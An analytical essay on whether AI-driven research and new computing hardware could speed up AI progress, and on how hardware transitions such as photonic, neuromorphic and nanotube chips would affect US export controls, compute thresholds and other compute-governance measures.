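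Some algorithmic gains depend on compute in another way, because they grow with model size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the transformer as an example. This is the design behind today's language models, and its advantage over its predecessor grows with scale. When a developer trains a bigger model, part of what looks like better algorithms is the larger effect of an old improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold. The difference could come from scale, methods that companies keep secret, or later stages of training, which the experiment left out.

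Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that gains from scale-dependent algorithms would shrink if compute stopped growing, but expects this to have little effect on companies' own estimates of their progress. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training compute doesn't change much in that time. The effect would be larger for estimates that compare models several years apart, as many public ones do.

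The strongest evidence that software progress can speed up without hardware is METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, which Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before. It also found that AI's contribution to research was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Whitfill and colleagues' model omits this effect because it gives research labour no role, and they say the model would stop applying if such a feedback loop took hold.

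Cotra also estimates how much the AI must be helping researchers. Growth in training compute did not speed up in the same way, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement varies with the square root of labour, and researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Staff at Anthropic estimate about 12 times.

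Forecasters can cite this result for either fast or slow progress. Doubling the pace took ten times as much labour, which shows how strongly compute and harder problems still hold research back. But AI labour can grow very quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* finds that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it has grown. If so, AI that could do all of the research might produce dramatically better AI within months, even on a fixed stock of chips. The limit on experiments and the months it takes to train each new model would slow this down, though Forethought thinks they might not prevent it.

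### Could AI researchers shorten a hardware transition?

If AI can make software researchers ten times as productive, it might do the same for engineers working on new chips. A transition would then arrive much sooner than the history of computing suggests. Whether that follows depends on how much of a transition consists of research:

length of transition = research time / speed-up + time to build and qualify factories

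Epoch AI's article on lead times gives figures for the second term. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, since the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits.

Suppose a new transistor would normally take ten years to get from the laboratory into mainstream use. If manufacturers can make it by upgrading existing factories, eight of those years are research, and making research ten times faster shortens the whole transition to 2.8 years. If they need new factories that take five years to build, the same speed-up shortens it to 5.5 years, and the transition would still take five years even if research were instant.

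This is generous to the AI researchers, because chip research is partly physical. A wafer typically spends two to three months going through an advanced factory. If engineers need ten rounds of test wafers, each depending on the results of the last, that takes about two years however quickly they think. Reliability tests also take time, because a manufacturer has to show that a device will last for years. AI could shorten these delays by reducing the number of rounds through better simulation, or by testing more variants in each round.

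Construction times are not fixed either. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and governments can shorten reviews. Robots might eventually speed up building work. Chip factories are harder to build faster than data centres because they depend on specialised machines from a few suppliers, which would also have to expand.

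AI would help most with chip architecture, because existing factories can make the new designs, and least with a new substrate that needed new materials, factories and machines. Dean expected automated chip design in 2027 but thought it would have little effect that soon, partly because companies would use most of their AI researchers on software, which gives quicker results. Automated design would raise the average chip's performance per unit of area to 2.4 times an H100's, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend.

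Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give these delays. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures modellers, thinks a year of very capable AI might be enough for automated hardware research and production to make a substantial difference. This was one reason for raising the estimated chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in under three years from the model's 43 percent to 60 percent. Epoch AI objects that models such as *GATE* don't explicitly include steps that must happen in sequence, so their recommended investment is implausibly rapid, such as $25 trillion at once.

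The two positions apply to somewhat different dates. On the fast view, AI becomes good enough to transform hardware research while still using silicon chips. Cotra now writes that a naive extrapolation of the recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. No hardware transition could affect a date that close. New hardware would then determine how many copies of such a system anyone could run after that date, and at what cost.

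On the slow view, algorithmic progress fades without growing compute, spending levels off around 2030, and AI still needs far more compute to do most human work. The rate of AI progress then depends on hardware improvements for decades. With flat spending, chips could reach the central estimate of the CMOS limit at about the time compute had grown 1000-fold. Any further growth would require a successor to CMOS.

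Lifland's own forecast from December 2025, made before METR's findings, gives an even chance that AI will be able to do all of a leading developer's coding by mid-2032, but a 10 percent chance that this will not happen until after 2085. Whether a successor to silicon arrives on time hardly affects the early half of that distribution, but it could move the late part by decades.

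## What hardware transitions mean for compute governance

In compute governance, governments use computing hardware to limit who can build advanced AI and to find out who is building it. Most of the rules are written for digital silicon chips from a few suppliers, so some could cover the wrong hardware if the way computers are built changes.

### Why governments chose hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, such as data and algorithms. Large AI systems are detectable because they need big buildings, permits and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable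 because officials can count chips and look up their speed.

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, which strengthens the other three. A government can track advanced chips fairly easily if only a few companies can make them.

Sastry and colleagues don't claim that these properties are permanent. They list hardware progress among the limits of compute governance and advise governments to periodically revisit which technologies they control. They also disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable.

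### The supply chain in late 2026

The steps that matter most are still in very few hands, although some of the market shares below are a year or more old.

| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One company |
| Leading logic factories | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC makes the large majority of advanced AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three companies make nearly all of it |
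| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Four American designers used at least 80 percent of TSMC's capacity in 2025 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei | Nvidia's Blackwell chips took 79 percent of tracked spending at the end of 2025 |

ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and the memory makers are South Korean and American. The United States can therefore control most of the chip supply chain through its own laws and agreements with friendly governments. It also applies its rules to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

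China is building its own chip supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites contrasting assessments of its progress. One puts Chinese manufacturing generations behind in key areas such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, while another describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be true, because good chip design can partly offset an older manufacturing process.

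A hardware transition would affect some steps of the supply chain more than others. A device with coarser features might not need EUV lithography, but it would still depend on the same three memory makers if it kept its data in HBM.

### How US rules define an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, lists controlled AI chips under entry 3A090. The legal text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" and a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. The formula is:

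TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so it counts as two operations. Nvidia's Rubin performs 35,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which is 17,500 MacTOPS:

TPP = 2 × 17,500 × 4 = 140,000

That is 29 times the threshold. Rubin runs half as fast at 8 bits, so its TPP comes out the same.

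The entry also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density is high enough. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic that uses non-planar transistors, such as finFETs. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

The word "digital" makes it unclear whether the export controls cover analog and photonic chips. The original rule of October 2022 had a separate line for analog computing units, which counted each of their operations as 8 bits. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that part of the entry with simpler criteria. The 2025 text lists "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" as examples of covered chips, but only in a note, and the main text still requires digital processing units.

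Most analog and photonic chips contain some digital circuits, and the formula adds up performance over "all processing units", so a lawyer could argue that the entry covers these chips. The formula would work for many of them. It uses the larger bit length of the two numbers being multiplied, so a chip with 8-bit inputs and weights equivalent to 4 bits counts at 8 bits. It would be harder to apply to a device that took in analog signals directly, because those signals have no bit length until a converter turns them into numbers.

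The doubt about coverage has little practical effect yet because the devices are slow. Lightmatter's photonic processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second. Even at 16 bits, its TPP would be about 1,050, below every threshold in the entry.

Under a related rule, chip factories must generally presume that a chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it is made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better, or uses non-planar transistors. An approved designer can rebut this presumption by attesting to the chip's performance. A transistor count below 30 billion can also rebut it, and the limit is somewhat higher in later years for chips without HBM. These tests suit silicon well, but process names and transistor counts would not reliably indicate performance on a new substrate. For example, a photonic chip made on a 90-nanometre process would not trigger the presumption, though the electronic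 chip beside it might.

### Export policy in 2026

American policy loosened in January and tightened in November. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously denied licences for such chips by default. They now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

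The H200's TPP is about 15,800, or a ninth of Rubin's. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad.

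The memory limit assumes that a chip fetches its data from separate memory. It would reveal little about the speed of an analog chip that stores its weights in place, because such a chip could be fast with hardly any memory bandwidth. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", and this limit might have to change.

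The largest disputes about legal scope in 2026 concerned who owns the buyer and where the chips are, not new devices. On 31 May the Bureau stated that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Trump administration officials disputed whether the earlier rules had left a gap.

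The November rule governs remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to bring protections for remote access into line with those for physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

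"Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12 million, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the next administration never enforced. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier data-centre deals contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

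As chips improve, it takes fewer of them to reach a fixed TPP limit. Reaching 12 million takes about 760 H100s but only 86 Rubins, which would fill little more than one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The chips' total power draw falls from about 530 kilowatts to 200. If chips keep getting faster, the rule would soon cover quite small installations, but its coverage would change little if progress stalled.

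### Thresholds for training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

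Both thresholds use training compute to estimate what a model can do, but better algorithms make that estimate less reliable each year. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so they would have fallen below the US threshold. Ansari points out that the rules also rely on figures developers report themselves, because no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them.

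As hardware improves, more developers can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold. At the end of 2025, training with 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $2 million, counting only the purchase price of the chips spread over their useful life. Five years later, the same training will cost about $270,000 if performance per dollar keeps growing 49 percent a year, but still about $2 million if hardware stalls. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary in light of developments such as "increased hardware efficiency", but it has no automatic formula for doing so.

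The legal definition of an operation could matter too. The Act defines a floating-point operation as one involving floating-point numbers, a way of representing numbers in a digital computer. Executive Order 14110 also counted integer operations. Strictly speaking, light passing through a photonic chip performs neither kind of operation.

A regulator could avoid this problem by counting the operations that the model requires instead of those that the hardware performs. The usual estimate is based on the model's parameters and training data, so it doesn't depend on the device. This method would work for a photonic or analog machine that trained an ordinary model, but it wouldn't work well for a system that never finishes training.

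### What data centres can report

Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report computing clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast internal networks. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. Ansari argues that the order at least showed that such reporting was administratively workable, although nobody tested how accurate or complete it would be.

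Cloud companies already keep much of the relevant information for billing, such as chip-hours, power use and network traffic. In one study that Ansari cites, software used such signals to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but the tests did not include customers trying to disguise their work. Electricity use alone is a cruder signal because climate simulations also run for long periods at high power. No published study gives its rate of false alarms.

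These measures depend on important AI work happening at large sites. Better chips shrink the site needed for any given amount of computing. At 8 bits, reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s drawing 35 megawatts, or 5,700 Rubins drawing 13 megawatts. If Snowcap's superconducting chips reached the company's target of 25 times today's performance per watt, the computing done by a 25-megawatt cluster today would need one megawatt. That is a small load for the industry, so satellite images or electricity records would be less likely to reveal it.

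### Mechanisms built into chips

Some researchers want to use chips to help enforce the rules after the chips are sold. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ready ones mostly involve monitoring or administration, such as billing records, export licences and physical inspections. The ones an international treaty would need most still require research. These include tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

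Location checks are closer to being ready. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows the chip is within a certain distance. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

A stronger measure would disable a chip unless it regularly received a valid digital licence. One design scatters 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once engineers add protection against physical attacks. The political objection is probably harder to overcome, because many countries would refuse to buy essential equipment that a foreign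 government could switch off.

All this assumes that transistors are plentiful and nearly free. The most advanced processors made from nanotubes or two-dimensional materials so far have too few transistors for even one of these security blocks. A photonic processor could carry the security circuits in its electronic part, as long as the optical part was useless without it.

### Is the period for building them closing?

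Ansari argues that the chance to build such mechanisms into chips won't last. Governments can require them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. A study he cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, the mechanisms would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, by which time manufacturing may be less concentrated.

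The first half of this argument is better supported than the second. Ansari describes the industry as of 2023 and doesn't estimate how long the concentration will last. One of his sources describes Chinese self-sufficiency as "years if not decades away". It is hard to tell from this whether 2034 would be too late.

The four years for deployment may be too long. Since AI chip sales are growing quickly, most of the world's capacity is always new. If all new chips had the mechanism and the computing power sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would make up this share of total capacity after *t* years:

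share = 1 − 1/2.5^t

After two years it would be 84 percent, even if nobody retired an old chip. At 1.2-fold growth it would be only 31 percent. A slowdown in hardware would therefore delay the mechanisms, but would also give governments more time before the most powerful systems arrived.

New kinds of hardware threaten this schedule less than silicon chips from rival producers do. Hardware still in the laboratory is unlikely to supply much of the world's compute by 2034, whereas China already makes silicon AI chips and is investing heavily in better ones.

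### Photonic chips without EUV

Some Chinese officials and executives see photonics as a way around the controls on chipmaking machines. *Controlling Light*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the economist Chen Wenling as saying in March 2023 that photonic chips could let China "change lanes and overtake". The president of Sintone, a Beijing company planning a production line, said China could make the chips because they don't need EUV machines.

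Good evidence supports the narrow claim that photonic chips can be made without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Optical components are much larger than modern transistors, so older tools can print them. According to CSIS, Lightmatter made its photonic parts with a 90-nanometre process, and researchers at Tsinghua University made a chip that combines light and analog electronics with a 180-nanometre process, which is decades old. Lightmatter's electronics used a 12-nanometre process, which is still well short of needing EUV.

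Results so far don't show that photonic chips can replace the ones China can't buy. The Tsinghua team reported 3,000 times the speed of a leading GPU and 4 million times the energy efficiency, but only on certain image-recognition tasks. Lightmatter's later, more general processor is less energy-efficient than an H100. Photonic processors also still need electronics and a lot of memory, and US rules separately control high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 12-nanometre chip in Lightmatter's design uses a finer process than the 16- and 14-nanometre ones that US controls target.

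CSIS concluded that optical computing was "possibly years, if not decades away", and nothing since then contradicts this. Optical links between ordinary chips are closer. By moving data faster, they could help a country with weaker processors get more performance from them. TPP would not reflect this gain because it measures only arithmetic.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips raise a different problem, because they are easy to make with existing silicon processes but hard to measure. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that AI rules rest on three assumptions that don't hold for these chips. The first is that more FLOP indicates more capability, but a neuromorphic chip computes with spikes and may use very few FLOP. The second is that auditors can inspect a model's fixed weights, but some of these chips change their weights while running.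 The third is that developers can document a fixed training data set, but a chip that keeps learning from its surroundings doesn't have one.

The points about weights and data are convincing for systems that do learn continuously, because a system that an auditor approved in January might be different by June.

The argument about FLOP is weaker than it looks. Kashif and colleagues illustrate it with IBM's NorthPole, which ran a language model of 3 billion parameters very efficiently. But NorthPole performs ordinary 4-bit arithmetic rather than computing with spikes, so anyone can calculate its TPP. The comparison with GPUs also somewhat favored NorthPole, because the GPUs used 16-bit numbers for part of the work. A chip that does compute with spikes would be harder to classify, but none has yet trained a model comparable to today's leading language models.

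### Which assumptions survive

The table shows how five kinds of hardware transition would affect the assumptions behind the main governance instruments. The entries are judgements, and they apply only if the new hardware is good enough to matter for advanced AI.

| Transition | Advanced chip factories are a bottleneck | TPP measures the chip | Training FLOP can be counted | Large sites are visible | Chips can hold security circuits |
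|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New process within silicon | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| New digital architecture | Holds | Weakens if memory or links matter more | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Photonics | Weakens: coarse optics, but advanced electronics and memory | Holds for digital inputs, but the legal wording is unclear | Holds for ordinary models | Weakens if much more efficient | Holds in the electronic part |
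| Neuromorphic chips | Weakens if older processes suffice | Fails for spikes | Fails for continuous learning | Weakens: systems may be small | Holds for digital designs |
| New substrate, such as nanotubes | Fails if it needs different factories | Holds if digital | Holds if digital | Weakens if much more efficient | Fails at first, for lack of transistors |

A hardware transition could weaken compute governance by making legal definitions outdated or by removing supply chain bottlenecks. A nanotube processor would be digital, so existing definitions would cover it, but ASML and TSMC might no longer be essential to making it. Neuromorphic chips would fall outside the definitions but would be made in the same factories. Legislators can amend definitions fairly easily, but they can't recreate a supply chain bottleneck.

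### Rules that don't depend on the device

Some existing measures would work with any kind of hardware. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, inspectors can visit sites, and electricity meters measure energy use the same way whether a machine computes with electrons or light. Tests of what a finished model can do don't depend on hardware either. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds will eventually need to be combined with such tests.

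Kashif and colleagues recommend building on NeuroBench to measure the hardware itself. NeuroBench is a set of tests from a group of academic and industrial laboratories that gives neuromorphic and conventional systems the same tasks and records accuracy, delay, power and energy per result. The tests would show how well a device does particular jobs, but the tasks are small by the standards of advanced AI, so a regulator would need larger ones.

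Export rules could also use measured performance. The January 2026 policy already requires an independent laboratory to confirm a chip's specifications. The same laboratory could measure how fast a device multiplies large matrices at a required accuracy, and the rule could apply to any device above a given speed. This would cover digital, analog and photonic chips without naming them. Testing would be slower and more expensive than reading a data sheet, and officials would have to choose the accuracy carefully, because analog devices do much better when the requirement is low.

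### How much warning governments would have

Governments should have time to adapt to a new type of computing hardware. A new transistor takes about ten years to get from the laboratory into mainstream use, and outsiders can usually see what the technology still lacks, such as memory or reliable manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security revises its chip rules far more often than once a decade, with major changes in 2023 and 2025 and two more in 2026. But regulators may not act on a change even when they can see it coming. The 2022 rule explicitly covered analog chips, but its replacement was less clear about them, even though companies were already developing such chips.

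A new supply chain might be concentrated too. EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and one company ended up making all the machines. The first factories for any new substrate would probably be few and expensive. That would preserve a bottleneck, but the United States and its allies might not control it. For example, the most advanced processor made from two-dimensional materials came from Fudan University in Shanghai.

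Good evidence supports the argument that advanced AI will still need conspicuous data centres. Chips have become steadily more efficient, but developers have used the efficiency gains to compute more, so the largest sites draw ever more power and have become easier to see. Smaller projects are harder to detect, because an amount of computing that needs a conspicuous site today may fit into an ordinary building in ten years.

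Distributed training could make AI development harder to monitor before any new chip does. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

Export controls may also affect how soon a transition happens. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which controls that are too strict backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while controls that are too lenient let restricted chips through. CSIS likewise warned that the restrictions could lead China to invest more in technologies such as photonics. Earlier alternatives to silicon had to beat it on price and performance in an open market. A Chinese alternative would only have to beat the silicon chips that China can make or buy, so it could find customers while still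 well behind the world's best chips.
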